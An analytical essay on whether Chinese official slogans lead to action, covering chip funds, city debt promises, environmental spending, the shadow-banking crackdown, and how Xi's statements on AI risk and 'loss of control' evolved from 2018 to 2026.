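The Chinese government stopped using the name "Made in China 2025" (中国制造2025) in official speech but kept increasing its spending on the chip industry, one of the plan's main goals. The State Council published this industrial plan in May 2015 and named ten priority sectors, including information technology and robotics. American officials attacked it during the trade war, and in March 2019 the premier left it out of his work report for the first time since its launch. That October the state set up its second national chip fund with about 204 billion yuan, up from 139 billion for the first fund in 2014. A third fund followed in May 2024 with 344 billion. These sums are not exactly the plan's budget, since the first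 fund is older than the plan.

### Clear and ambiguous directives

The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang offers a way to understand these differences. She argued that Beijing governs through a mix of vague and clear instructions that serve different purposes, whereas scholars had long believed that it relied on vague instructions and catchy slogans. She called directives black if they clearly authorise something, red if they clearly forbid it, and grey if they leave officials room to decide.

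Rural industry shows how a black directive can follow a grey one. In 1979 the State Council neither endorsed nor banned enterprises owned by village collectives, and told local governments to act according to local conditions. This grey directive let some places experiment cautiously. The experiments did well, and in 1984 the centre issued a black directive telling officials to support such enterprises, whose number then rose dramatically across the country. By contrast, a red directive on water in 2011 capped the country's yearly consumption at 670 billion cubic metres, divided this into quotas and made officials answerable for them.

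Ang sorted 4,923 central directives from 1978 to 2017 by the keywords they contained. She classed 23 per cent as ambiguous (grey) and 34 per cent as clear (20 per cent black and 14 per cent red). Most of the rest were routine notices. The grey share was highest, at 59 per cent, in new industries such as e-commerce and artificial intelligence, which regulators did not yet understand well.

*Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2025) classifies individual paragraphs rather than whole documents, because one document can contain several kinds of instruction. It also adds the categories yellow, for orders under heavy pressure, and charcoal, for explicit calls to be flexible.

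| Colour | Message to officials | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Black | You can | The government encourages private business |
| Red | You cannot | No agency may divert subsidy money |
| Grey | You may or may not | "Relevant departments" should weigh the pros and cons |
| Charcoal | Do it flexibly | Promote a technology through local experiments |
| Yellow | You must | Meet this target by any means; your evaluation depends on it |

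Trained annotators agreed closely on these labels. A language model trained on their work then labelled the more than two million remaining paragraphs, from documents issued between 1949 and 2023.

The monetary formula of December 2024 was black by these categories, because it authorised one institution, the central bank, to do something it could do at once. But the word "timely" left the bank to decide when to cut and by how much, so the formula predicted the direction of policy better than its size.

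Xi's instructions on common prosperity were mostly ambiguous. In 2021 he made Zhejiang a demonstration area and told other regions to explore methods suited to local conditions and proceed gradually. A province could comply by running a small pilot, and no official missed a target when the leadership turned to other priorities.

Officials could stop using the name "Made in China 2025" without cancelling the policies under it, because it was a label for more specific instructions. The plan included numerical goals, such as making 70 per cent of core components and materials in China by 2025, and the chip funds had their own budgets and managers.

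Such explanations are easy to fit to cases whose outcomes are already known. The weak property market and the trade war could explain much of what happened to the second and third phrases, regardless of the colour of their directives. A better test would classify many directives before checking which led to spending or enforcement. Ang's categories describe what the centre asks for, but officials can evade even a clear order, as the provinces did when they adjusted their figures to stay under the death ceilings. Still, the kind of instruction behind a phrase seems to matter more than how often leaders repeat the phrase.

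### When a reversal uses different words

Leaders may also change a policy without changing its official wording. In his October 2022 congress report, Xi praised the party for sticking to "dynamic zero-Covid" without wavering. On 7 December the authorities abandoned most of the policy's restrictions. Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, point out that the language used for the policy shifted from epidemic control at the start to economic growth and social stability at the end. A search for changes to the original phrase could easily have missed the reversal.

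Chang and colleagues therefore compare whole directives in pairs, one earlier and one later. They first ask whether both concern the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continues, expands, restricts or reverses that policy. Experts labelled 1,000 pairs this way, and the researchers trained a language model on the labels.

The model's labels matched these about as well as two experts' labels matched each other. The experts did not agree very well, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reversals were the easiest to recognise, because later directives often explicitly repeal earlier ones. In 20 cases, both experts judged that a directive had continued, expanded or restricted a policy, but they chose the same one of these three labels in only 7.

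Chang and colleagues then applied the model to China's AI policy from 1980 to 2024. They found 1,147 expansions, 86 restrictions and 18 reversals under Xi. Most changes of direction came from the national level, where they made up 9.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 1.6 per cent in the provinces, which mainly continued existing policies.

The researchers conclude that Chinese AI policy has not steadily tightened, contrary to what Western media often suggest, but their categories don't quite support this conclusion. They define an expansion as an increase in a policy's coverage, resources, obligations or strictness, so a new subsidy for AI companies and a new safety requirement would both count as expansions. A relaxed safety requirement would count as a restriction. The figures show that the government has been doing more about AI, but not how much of that activity was promotion and how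 much was precaution.

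## Whether risk-prevention slogans are followed by money and restraint

A government that promises to prevent a danger can act on the promise by spending money on prevention, holding back from something it would otherwise do, or changing the law. Spending is usually the easiest, since it pays for projects and jobs. Restraint is harder, because officials give up growth or revenue now to avoid a loss that may never come. City debt is a good test of restraint in China, because researchers can compare what a city government said about borrowing at the start of a year with how much it then borrowed.

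### Cities that promised to restrain their debts

For many years Chinese rules stopped local governments from borrowing from banks or issuing bonds in their own name. So they set up local investment companies (城投公司), which borrowed for roads, drains and new districts. The companies were the legal debtors, but investors assumed the city would pay if a company could not. *Local Governments' Postures and the Actual Issuance of Urban Construction Investment Bonds in China* (Guo and Xu, 2019) explains that officials liked this arrangement because they could build roads and leave their successors to repay the debt. The median bond ran for five years, while a city's top officials usually stayed for three or four.

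Guo and Xu collected 3,633 government work reports from 308 cities, covering 2006 to 2017. A program picked out sentences that mentioned debt, and the researchers read them to decide whether each report supported local borrowing or promised to restrain it. They found support in 1,629 reports and promises of restraint in 1,028, with some reports containing both. In 2014, for example, Huanggang said it would control debt risk and, on that basis, make its financing companies bigger and stronger.

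They then matched the reports to 8,755 bonds. Of the cities that issued no bonds in a given year, 21.4 per cent had promised restraint at the start of that year, compared with 57.4 per cent of the cities that issued 11 or more.

Much of this gap probably reflects differences in period and type of city. Promises of restraint became common after 2014, when the central government began to press cities about debt, and bond issues were also near their peak in those years. When Guo and Xu compared each city with itself over time and adjusted for the year, each extra bond raised the probability of a promise by only 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Ten extra bonds would raise it by 5 to 7 points, far less than the raw gap of 36 points. Still, more bonds made a promise of restraint more likely, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the promises were meant literally.

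The number of bonds a city already had outstanding did not affect whether it promised restraint, although heavy existing debt is the best reason to do so. Cities were more likely to promise restraint when the government above them had done so, which suggests that the promise was partly a declaration of position.

### Why promise restraint and then borrow?

Guo and Xu think cities made the promises to reassure lenders. Investors worry when a city plans to sell many bonds and demand more interest, but a promise of restraint may calm them. To test this, Guo and Xu compared the interest on 7,212 bonds with the interest on central government bonds of the same length. The difference, called the spread, averaged about 2.4 percentage points. Spreads rose as a city issued more bonds if it had not promised restraint, but did not rise significantly if it had. Guo and Xu conclude that it was rational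 for a city to "signal left and turn right", meaning to promise restraint while selling many bonds.

The benefit is smaller than this makes it sound. In their combined estimate, a promise of restraint went with a spread 0.146 points higher to begin with, and then 0.005 points lower for each bond the city issued that year. Compared with a similar city that made no promise, this gives:

- 10 bonds: 0.146 − 0.050 = 0.096 points more interest
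- 40 bonds: 0.146 − 0.200 = 0.054 points less interest

A city would have to issue about 29 bonds in a year for the promise to be associated with cheaper borrowing, and the average city issued about two. The promise may not have caused the higher starting cost, because cities in financial trouble could be both more likely to promise restraint and riskier to lend to. But if so, it may not have caused the discount for heavy borrowers either. Saving on interest is therefore a plausible motive for a few very large borrowers and a weak one for everyone else.

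Superiors are a more likely audience for most cities. A party secretary who is about to borrow heavily has the most to fear from a provincial official who asks about debt, and he can answer by pointing to a sentence about preventing risk in the work report. That sentence hardly constrains him, since the report does not limit how many bonds the city's companies may issue.

The data cannot show whether the promises were insincere. A city that issued 12 bonds after promising restraint might have issued 20 without the promise. It might also have used the new bonds to pay off more expensive loans, which would reduce its risk without reducing the number of bonds. Guo and Xu also don't know what each city was planning when it wrote its report, so they use the bonds it later issued. This is a reasonable substitute because approval usually takes about a year. For example, one transport company in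 Wuxi registered a bond in October 2016 and sold it in October 2017.

Guo and Xu also tried to isolate cause and effect by using borrowing in similar cities of the same province to predict each city's own borrowing, and they got the same result. However, a province whose cities are all borrowing heavily may tell them all to talk about debt risk, in which case the neighbours' borrowing would affect a city's language directly rather than through its own borrowing. It is safer to conclude only that a city's promise of restraint did not predict lower borrowing.

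Promises to spend seem to be a better guide. *Fiscal Policy Communication Signals and LGFV Bond Credit Spreads in China* found that local government investment companies issued more bonds when city work reports from 1993 to 2023 used more language about fiscal expansion. Investors demanded higher spreads when that language pointed to short-term debt pressure and accepted lower ones when it pointed to long-term growth.

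### Provinces were more balanced than cities

Work reports cover everything a government does, so a sentence about debt may get little thought, whereas budget reports focus on money. *Logical Analysis of Local Government's Debt Governance* (Diao and Sun, 2024) compared the language of budget reports with actual borrowing and found that local governments often responded to rising debt risk by putting more emphasis on preventing it. This differs from Guo and Xu's finding that existing bonds had no effect on what cities said. Finance officials may follow debt more closely than the people who draft work reports, or the two studies may have measured debt differently.

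The borrowing mostly followed the goal of steady growth. Provincial governments gave roughly equal weight to growth and risk, while city governments favoured growth, especially in their actions. Governments in the east balanced the two more evenly than those in the centre and west.

A province may find it easier to be careful because cities build most of the roads and the province can tell them to slow down, whereas a city that slows down loses its own projects. Poorer regions also have less tax revenue to fall back on, so restraint hurts them more. Neither explanation requires provincial officials to be more sincere than city officials.

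### Environmental promises and spending

Environmental protection is different, because a government can show it means what it says by spending more. Shi, Shi and Guo (2019), in *Environmental slogans and action*, studied about 600 work reports from 30 provinces between 1998 and 2017. Provinces wrote more about the environment after 2006, when it became part of cadre evaluation, but how much they wrote did not correlate significantly with how much they invested in environmental protection.

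Provinces that took a firmer tone, with words such as "must" (必须) and "resolutely" (坚决), did invest more, particularly in regions with a lot of polluting industry. Much of the money went on controlling industrial waste gas. Guo and Xu cite a similar result from 230 cities, where growth targets affected pollution when a city promised to "ensure" a rate of growth or to grow by a certain figure "or above", but not when it promised "around" that figure. An official who writes "around 8 per cent" has an excuse if growth falls short, so a firmly worded promise is slightly harder to back out of.

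*The impact of government environmental attention on public health*, a later study of 31 provinces, reached a more optimistic conclusion about whether the amount of language matters. It counted 440 environmental terms in the future plans section of each report from 2004 to 2017. A 1 per cent increase in these terms was associated with a 0.53 per cent increase in environmental investment. There was no such link before 2006, and the study attributes its later appearance to the change in cadre evaluation.

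The two studies may be compatible. Eight of the twenty years in Shi and colleagues' data came before the evaluation change, so a link that appeared only afterwards would be harder to see. But the later study had only two years of data from before 2006, or at most 62 reports, which is too few to show that there was no link then. In its model, a 1 per cent increase in environmental terms is also associated with 0.15 per cent fewer maternal deaths per birth. That is a large effect for a few extra words, which suggests that the word count partly reflects other improvements in the same provinces.

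In central and western provinces, 1 per cent more environmental terms went with 0.79 per cent more investment, but in the east there was no significant link. Eastern governments mostly wrote about pollution by companies, which they expected the companies to clean up. Central and western governments wrote more about nature reserves and ecological compensation, which are paid for from public budgets. So language was a better guide to spending where the government itself had to pay for what it promised.

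Other research also finds that spending rises with official attention, though not always strongly. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *The Government's Environmental Attention and the Sustainability of Environmental Protection Expenditure*, related changes in provincial attention to changes in environmental spending and got a coefficient of about 0.05 to 0.06. If both are proportional changes, as the ranges in the data suggest, a province that doubled its attention to the environment would raise spending by an extra 5 or 6 per cent. *Government Environmental Concern and Corporate Environmental Governance* covers listed companies from 2001 to 2018. Where governments gave the environment more attention in their work reports, companies invested more in protecting it and were more likely to receive environmental subsidies and to pay pollution fees.

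*Do Local Government Disclosures Affect Firm Valuation?* (Gong, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that when local governments' reports described the coming year in a more positive tone, local listed companies received more grants and paid lower tax rates. Investors reacted to what the reports said about business conditions but not to what they said about public welfare. Officials have strong reasons to keep promises to business, so these promises are a much easier test of whether action follows words than debt is.

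Who leads a province also matters. Lu (2023), in *Leadership Rotations and the Convergence of Subnational Economic Policies in China*, found that provinces that had the same leader at different times used more similar language in their reports, and divided their spending more similarly, than other pairs of provinces. In one of Lu's examples, Wang Jun promoted coal mine safety as the second-ranking leader of Shanxi and continued those policies when he later led Inner Mongolia. But the similarity between provinces tended to fade soon after a leader left, so a province's commitment to prevention may last only as long as one official's posting.

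### The drive against financial risk

Before AI became a national concern, the party's best-known "bottom line" was about finance. Officials had to "hold the bottom line" of preventing systemic financial risk (守住不发生系统性金融风险的底线), meaning a failure that spreads through the whole financial system. Unlike the cities' promises about debt, this slogan came with a national campaign.

Its main target was shadow banking, lending outside the normal rules for banks. Suppose a bank is not allowed to lend to a property developer. It sells savers an investment product that pays more than a deposit and passes their money to a trust company, which lends it to the developer. The loan does not appear on the bank's balance sheet, so the bank sets aside no capital against it. The savers assume the bank will repay them if the developer fails. If many such loans go bad at once, the bank must either cover losses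 it has not prepared for or let its customers panic. According to the banking regulator's *China Shadow Banking Report* (2020), this kind of lending grew by more than 20 per cent a year after 2008.

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Shadow Financing in China* (2020) reports that China's central bank began scoring banks' risk-taking every quarter in 2016 and extended the scores to off-balance-sheet products in 2017. Banks with poor scores could face higher reserve requirements and more expensive loans from the central bank. In 2017 regulators also announced that sellers of investment products could no longer guarantee savers' money or borrow to invest in those products.

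The campaign gave institutions new powers. The State Council set up a Financial Stability and Development Committee in 2017 to coordinate the regulators. In 2018 the government merged the banking and insurance regulators so that companies could no longer avoid one agency's rules by moving business under the other's supervision. The merged regulator fined offenders heavily. Yicai Global's *China Financial Watchdog Talks Up Progress in Preventing Defusing Risks* reports 6 billion yuan in fines over two years, more than in the previous decade.

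Xi named preventing major risks as the first of "three tough battles" at the party congress in October 2017, ahead of reducing poverty and pollution. Regulators had already started to tighten the rules in 2016, so the slogan did not start the campaign, but it probably helped them keep going when banks and borrowers complained.

### What shrank

Caixin's *China's $13 Trillion Shadow Banking Sector Gets Clearer Definition* (2020) reports the regulator's own figures, which show that shadow banking, broadly defined, fell from a peak of 100.4 trillion yuan in 2017 to 84.8 trillion at the end of 2019. Under a narrower definition that covers the riskier products, it fell by 12 trillion to 39.14 trillion. The Reserve Bank of Australia estimates that a similar narrow measure fell from over 60 per cent of GDP to about 40 per cent.

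The regulator first published these definitions in December 2020, after most of the reduction had happened, so it was judging its own success by a measure it had defined afterwards. It also left out some kinds of lending for which it had no data, such as consumer loans by unlicensed companies. Even so, a fall of this size would be hard to invent, because it had visible downsides. Trust companies lent less to most sectors, and private companies that could not get bank loans lost a source of credit. Economic growth was already slowing at the time, so accepting this loss of credit was real restraint.

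Peer-to-peer lending, in which websites match savers directly with borrowers, disappeared. The authorities had at first supported it as a form of "internet finance". In 2016 they banned the platforms from guaranteeing returns and limited how much each person could borrow. Many platforms, some of them frauds, ran into trouble in mid-2018, and regulators then banned new ones. By the end of 2019 only 343 were still active. Xinhua's *China's P2P platform number falls to zero* (2020) reports that the number fell from a peak of about 5,000 to zero by mid-November 2020.

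The crackdown on peer-to-peer lending was the campaign's most complete success, but one of the smallest by value. At their peak, peer-to-peer loans equalled only 0.85 per cent of bank lending. Many platforms would have failed even without regulatory action, and their lenders were private savers, who had much less influence over policy than a bank or a city government.

Restraint weakened when the pandemic hurt the economy. The South China Morning Post's *China estimates shadow banking worth US$12.9 trillion* cites an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that shadow banking grew by 650 billion yuan in the first half of 2020. The authorities also gave companies until the end of 2021 to meet the rules on investment products, one of several postponements. But the retreat was limited, and Caixin reported that the core part of shadow banking was still 2.8 per cent smaller in September 2020 than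 a year earlier.

### What kept growing

Shadow banking is only one way to borrow. The People's Bank of China's *China Financial Stability Report 2021* gives the total debt of companies, households and government as a percentage of GDP. This ratio rose by about 13 percentage points a year from 2008 to 2016. From 2017 to 2019 it rose by about 2 points a year and stayed near 250 per cent. In 2020 it jumped by 23.5 points to 279.4 per cent, partly because the pandemic slowed GDP growth and partly because the government deliberately increased borrowing.

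The stability before 2020 combined a fall in company debt, of 7.6 percentage points of GDP over the three years, with continued household borrowing. Household debt reached 65.1 per cent of GDP at the end of 2019 and 72.5 per cent a year later. The campaign reduced the debts that regulators had singled out, but other debts partly replaced them.

Local governments largely escaped the squeeze, because the centre gave them another way to borrow. Under a policy it called "opening the front door and closing the back door", they could sell bonds openly, within yearly quotas, but were supposed to stop borrowing through companies. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *China's Local Government Bond Market* reports that, in the middle of the campaign, the centre raised the quota for 2019 by almost a third, to 3.1 trillion yuan, to increase investment in infrastructure.

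Xinhua's *China issues more local govt bonds in 2019* (2020) puts official local government debt at about 21.3 trillion yuan at the end of 2019. Cao Yedong's *地方政府专项债券2026年上半年发行情况及展望* (2026), a rating agency's review of the bond market, puts it at 57.9 trillion by mid-2026. Part of the increase is old debt that governments moved from their companies to their own books, which makes it cheaper and easier to monitor. But the main programme for these transfers is worth 10 trillion yuan, which would account for less than a third of the increase even if governments had already used all of it.

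The law changed before borrowing did. In October 2014, the finance ministry ruled that local investment companies should stop issuing new bonds on cities' behalf after 2016. Hu and Zeng (2026) explain in *地方债务治理与城市产业升级* that the revised Budget Law, which took effect in 2015, made the two-door policy explicit. The companies kept issuing bonds for cities because cities still needed the money and investors still expected cities to pay.

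The new law led to reforms that made local governments publish their debts, and this part of the legal change does seem to have helped. Hong, Wan and Qi (2025), in *透明度提升与地方债务可持续性*, compared cities before and after they began publishing and found that it helped control the size of their debts. Unlike a promise in a work report, a published figure gives superiors and investors something to check.

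### More pressure behind the same promise

The central government tried again in 2023, with a programme to clear local governments' hidden debts. It later added the 10 trillion yuan package and set a deadline of mid-2027. The package lets local governments replace hidden debts with official bonds, but does not pay the debts off. According to S&P China's (标普信评) *2025 两会政策解码* (2025), interest rates on the 2 trillion yuan of replacement bonds issued in 2024 were on average more than 2.5 percentage points lower than on the old debts. That would save local governments roughly 50 billion yuan a year.

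Officials now face punishment as well. In 2025 the finance ministry published two lists of offenders, including the cities of Shenyang, Xiamen and Chengdu. The first list included places that had falsely reported clearing their debts. In the cases on the second list, local governments had made state-owned companies borrow or advance money for public projects. Penalties in those cases ranged from a warning to expulsion from the party and dismissal from public office, according to S&P China's summary.

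This time some restraint followed. In 2024, investment companies repaid over 250 billion yuan more in bonds than they issued, according to S&P China. From 2006 to 2017, more promises of restraint had gone with more bonds, so the contrast suggests that deadlines and punishment matter. But land sales had collapsed by 2024, which made the companies less attractive to lenders whatever the ministry did. Some companies in Shandong, Zhejiang and Jiangsu also sold bonds abroad, often at high interest rates. And the ministry's lists show that some officials kept borrowing secretly despite the risk to their careers.

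The central government's own priorities conflicted. In the national work report of March 2025, it promised to hold the bottom line on systemic risk, while the quota for local government special bonds rose by 12.8 per cent to a record 4.4 trillion yuan. *China Retains USD638.3 Billion Special Bond Quota to Fund Local Projects* (Chen, 2026) reports the same quota for 2026. Part of it was for replacing hidden debts and paying overdue bills, and part for new construction.

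Caixin's *China Seeks Stronger Policies for Local Government Debt Cleanup* (2026) reports that at a meeting in May 2026 the State Council called for stronger policies to finish cleaning up local government debt on time. Xinhua's commentary on the meeting began with the formulation about integrating development and security. It quoted a government economist, He Daixin, who said that clearing debt was the means and development was the purpose. A local official could reasonably conclude that he should reduce his government's debt only as far as growth allowed.

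### When promises led to action

The cases differ in who could enforce the promise, what that authority could measure and what happened to people who broke it.

| Promise | Enforced by | Measured by | Penalty | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities restrain debt, 2006–2017 | Mostly the cities themselves | No limit in the promise | None in the promise | More bonds |
| Provinces protect the environment, after 2006 | Superiors who evaluate cadres | Pollution targets | Poorer chance of promotion | More spending in some regions |
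| Shadow banking shrinks, 2016–2019 | Central bank and banking regulator | Quarterly scores for banks | Fines and dearer central bank loans | A fall of 12 trillion yuan on the narrow measure |
| Peer-to-peer lending becomes safe, 2016–2020 | Banking regulator | Number of platforms and their loans | Closure | No platforms left |
| Cities clear hidden debt, since 2023 | Finance ministry | Remaining hidden debt | Up to dismissal and expulsion from the party | Fewer company bonds in 2024, but some new hidden debt |

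Naming a responsible agency seems to matter most when that agency is separate from the people who have to change. The banking regulator gained power by restricting other people's lending. A city that limited its own companies' borrowing lost roads and tax revenue, and only its leaders could enforce the limits day to day. This helps explain why the central government shrank shadow banking faster than cities shrank their debts.

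Measurable targets also help, and financial risk is easier to measure than many other dangers. Financial crises are rare, but every quarter regulators can count the risky loans that might cause one. Pollution can also be measured. According to *Local Governance in China*, binding limits on sulphur dioxide and water pollution from 2006, and later compulsory monitoring of fine particles, changed local officials' incentives. But numbers can mislead, as they did when provinces adjusted their accident figures to stay under the death ceilings.

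A budget line matters much more when a slogan calls for spending than when it calls for restraint. A nature reserve needs money every year, whereas closing a lending website costs the government little. The clearest evidence is that environmental language was accompanied by investment mainly in regions where public budgets had to pay.

Punishment is harder to judge because leaders tend to introduce it along with an agency and a target. No study here varies one condition while holding the others fixed. The conditions may also result from the leaders' determination rather than being a separate cause of action, because leaders who really want a policy will name an agency, set a target and punish failure. This hardly matters to an outsider who wants to predict what will happen, since these steps are easier to observe than determination.

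The regulators, scores and penalties do not bind China's leaders. All were still in place in 2020, when the central government chose to increase public borrowing to support the economy through the pandemic.

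## What Chinese leaders have said about AI risk, and what officials repeated

In the campaign against shadow banking, regulators backed a slogan about risk with fines. In a few statements since 2018, China's leaders have also promised to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Their wording has become more specific, but some of the strongest phrases appeared only once or changed from one statement to the next.

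### From one sentence to a paragraph

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. Gao Wen, a computer scientist at Peking University, gave the lecture, and Xi Jinping then gave instructions. DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, translated the official summary (*Translation*, 2018). Nearly all of Xi's instructions in it are about research, industry and public services. The summary has one sentence on risk, near the end, after a list of uses for AI in fields such as education, medicine and public security. Officials had to "strengthen the analysis and prevention of potential risks", protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI was "secure, reliable, and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控).

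In July 2024 a Central Committee plenum called for a system of oversight to ensure AI safety (建立人工智能安全监管制度). This was a single clause in a long decision, but the whole committee had approved the text, whereas a study session summary reports only the views of the most powerful leader.

The second study session on AI took place on 25 April 2025, with a lecture by Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published the summary in Chinese and English as *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. One of its eight paragraphs is about risk. Xi said AI brought unprecedented opportunities and also "unprecedented risks and challenges" (前所未遇风险挑战). He told officials to work faster on laws, policies and ethical rules, and to build a system for "technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系).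 He ended with the same three adjectives as in 2018.

In principle, an agency in such a system would track what AI models can do, warn others when it sees a danger, and follow a plan for who acts next. The summary does not specify what the agency should measure or what would count as an emergency.

Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how closely it matched earlier messages, and noted that it did not mention large language models or artificial general intelligence. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, of the consultancy Concordia AI, thought Xi had given existing priorities more emphasis. These views are compatible, since Xi gave risk more space and asked for something officials could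 build, but still named no particular technology or disaster.

The origin of the monitoring phrase is unclear. Wagner and Zhou point out that ethics guidelines from 2021 and the national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, refer to similar mechanisms. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, the phrase more closely resembles papers that a new Chinese AI safety association circulated at a summit in Paris that month. Those papers proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks.

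The emergency plan is the simpler explanation, because Chinese officials already use this vocabulary for floods and epidemics. If the phrase came from there, we can infer little from it about which AI disasters the leaders had in mind. The two sources may also be connected through Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who lectured the Politburo on emergency management in 2019 and has written about AI safety. But there is no evidence that he helped write the phrase.

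Xi's words were identical in the two Chinese texts, but their English translations differ. The word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security. DigiChina translated it as "secure" in 2018, while Georgetown's translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) has "safety, reliability, and controllability". A reader who compared only the translations might think that Xi had moved from national security to the safety of the technology.

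"Controllable" (可控) is ambiguous as well. In the 2025 summary, it also appears in the phrase 自主可控, which describes chips and software that do not depend on foreign suppliers. Counting the word would therefore mix concerns about dangerous AI with concerns about American export controls.

### "Loss of control"

On 30 January 2026, the Politburo studied "future industries", which include quantum technology, nuclear fusion and robots. According to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, the official summary's only instruction on risk was to "guard against related risks" (防范相关风险).

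Four months later, the party journal *Qiushi* published the speech itself, *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (Xi, 2026), which Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, has translated. The Chinese text is much more specific than the summary. Xi repeated the 2025 monitoring phrase word for word and asked officials to prepare for new risks such as "technological loss of control, ethical failures and data misuse" (技术失控、伦理失范、数据滥用).

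An official summary can therefore leave out the most interesting words about risk, so Xi may have used a phrase in 2018 or 2025 even if the summary omits it. The *Qiushi* text proves that the leadership was willing to print the phrase by June, but not that Xi said it in January, because editors may have revised the speech before publishing it.

Xi applied the idea to AI on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The second of his four points was "strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability" (强化风险意识，确保安全可控). In the bilingual text, he warned of "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险). Inherent risks come from the technology itself, for example when a model behaves unpredictably, and secondary risks come from its effects and uses. He again called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and said AI must remain "always under human control"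 (始终处于人类控制之下), a phrase already used in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. He also said that the faster AI advances, the more promptly governments must improve "measures to forestall loss of control" (防范失控的措施).

In DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group noted that leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks or in a brief list, whereas Xi had now given it its own heading. She added that he had also paid more attention to AI safety at a national science conference on 8 July.

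Other parts of the language became weaker. In Shanghai, Xi did not repeat "unprecedented risks" and said that AI held huge opportunities and faced "governance challenges" (治理挑战). In 2025 he was instructing party officials, who had to act on what he said, whereas in Shanghai he spoke as president to foreign guests and recommended monitoring and emergency systems to all countries. So his more precise description of the danger did not come with a more precise order to Chinese officials.

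He also said that China had always placed "equal emphasis on development and security" (发展和安全并重). He had first used this wording in May 2014, when few officials repeated it. In the official English version, China places "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which omits the equal ranking of the two.

### Where the "bottom line" appears

"Bottom-line thinking" (底线思维) does not appear in the summaries of 2018 and 2025, in the plenum's clause on AI or in the Shanghai speech. In Shanghai, Xi used a related phrase, "build a firm safety bottom line" (筑牢安全底线). The official translators wrote "strengthen the line of security", which leaves out the term "bottom line".

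A "safety bottom line" is a minimum standard, which a regulator can enforce by, for example, banning certain outputs, while "bottom-line thinking" means planning for the worst case. A government could enforce a minimum standard for years without ever considering what the worst AI accident would look like.

Xi came close to linking the term to AI in January 2019, in a speech to provincial and ministerial leaders at a seminar on bottom-line thinking and major risks. In a passage on science and technology, he asked for an early-warning system and for faster legislation on AI, gene editing, self-driving cars and several other fields. But the speech also covered politics, the economy and foreign affairs, so AI was one of many dangers he discussed.

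A government-appointed expert committee applied the term directly to AI in the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence* of September 2021. The article on risk prevention calls for stronger "bottom-line thinking and risk awareness" (底线思维和风险意识), repeats Xi's 2018 words about analysing potential risks, and calls for early-warning mechanisms. The norms are advice from specialists and rank far below a plenum decision. Xi wants a safety bottom line for AI, and government advisers have recommended bottom-line thinking about it, but these texts do not show Xi applying the advisers' phrase to AI.

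Official writers were using the term "bottom-line thinking" about typhoons in July 2026. A Xinhua story in China Information News (2026), the statistics bureau's newspaper, credited Xi with having used bottom-line thinking when he ran Zhejiang province more than twenty years ago. His rule was that it is better to take precautions ten times and find nine of them unnecessary than to be unprepared once. When a typhoon struck Zhejiang on 11 July, the province moved more than 2.68 million people, suspended classes at 12,154 schools and similar institutions, and stopped work on 830 building sites.

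Typhoons hit Zhejiang often, so they are not themselves a tail risk. But this rule requires officials to accept many false alarms, and the province accepted the cost of acting on it. Xi's published remarks on AI contain no comparable instruction about how much growth to give up for a danger that may never appear.

### Which phrases are formulations

Wang's four marks of a tifa are a fixed political judgement, authority from the leaders, distribution through the party, and usually a tension between two aims. Xi himself used all the phrases below, so they all have some authority. They differ mainly in whether their wording has stayed the same and how widely party media have spread them.

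| Phrase | Use by Xi | Formulation? |
|---|---|---|
| "Secure, reliable, and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) | Unchanged in 2018, 2025 and July 2026 | Yes |
| "Technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response" (技术监测、风险预警、应急响应) | Unchanged in 2025 and twice in 2026 | Yes |
| "Strengthen risk awareness, ensure safety and controllability" (强化风险意识，确保安全可控) | July 2026 | Probably |
| "Always under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下) | July 2026, after China's governance initiative of October 2023 | Probably |
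| "Build a firm safety bottom line" (筑牢安全底线) | July 2026 | Doubtful, because it is a general expression |
| "Loss of control" (失控) | Different wording in January and July 2026 | Not yet |
| "Unprecedented risks and challenges" (前所未遇风险挑战) | April 2025, not repeated in July 2026 | No |

None of these phrases joins two competing aims, but Xi usually uses them near a broader formulation that does, the one about development and security. In Shanghai he also compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Wang counts other phrases as tifa even though they don't join competing aims, so this doesn't rule out the first two.

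"Always under human control" has been in official use since at least 2023. Among these statements, the line about risk awareness first appears in the Shanghai speech. Central media have repeated both word for word, but their inclusion in the next party congress report, due in 2027, would be a much better sign that the party has settled on them.

"Loss of control" interests foreign specialists most, but its wording is less settled than that of the older phrases, so officials who want to repeat it have no standard version to copy. They will have one if Xi keeps using the words "measures to forestall loss of control" in future speeches.

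### What central media and party organisations passed on

The party distributed these speeches quickly. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, published *Accelerating Forward-Looking Layout and Development of Future Industries* (Li, 2026) in the *People's Daily* on 1 June 2026, the day *Qiushi* printed Xi's speech on future industries. The article opened with Xi's call for new breakthroughs. The science minister, Yin Hejun, responded the same day with *Leading the Development of Future Industries Through High-Level Self-Reliance* (Yin, 2026), which began with the technologies that the party wants to turn into new sources of growth. Both ministers are responsible for developing industries or technologies, so these were natural places to start.

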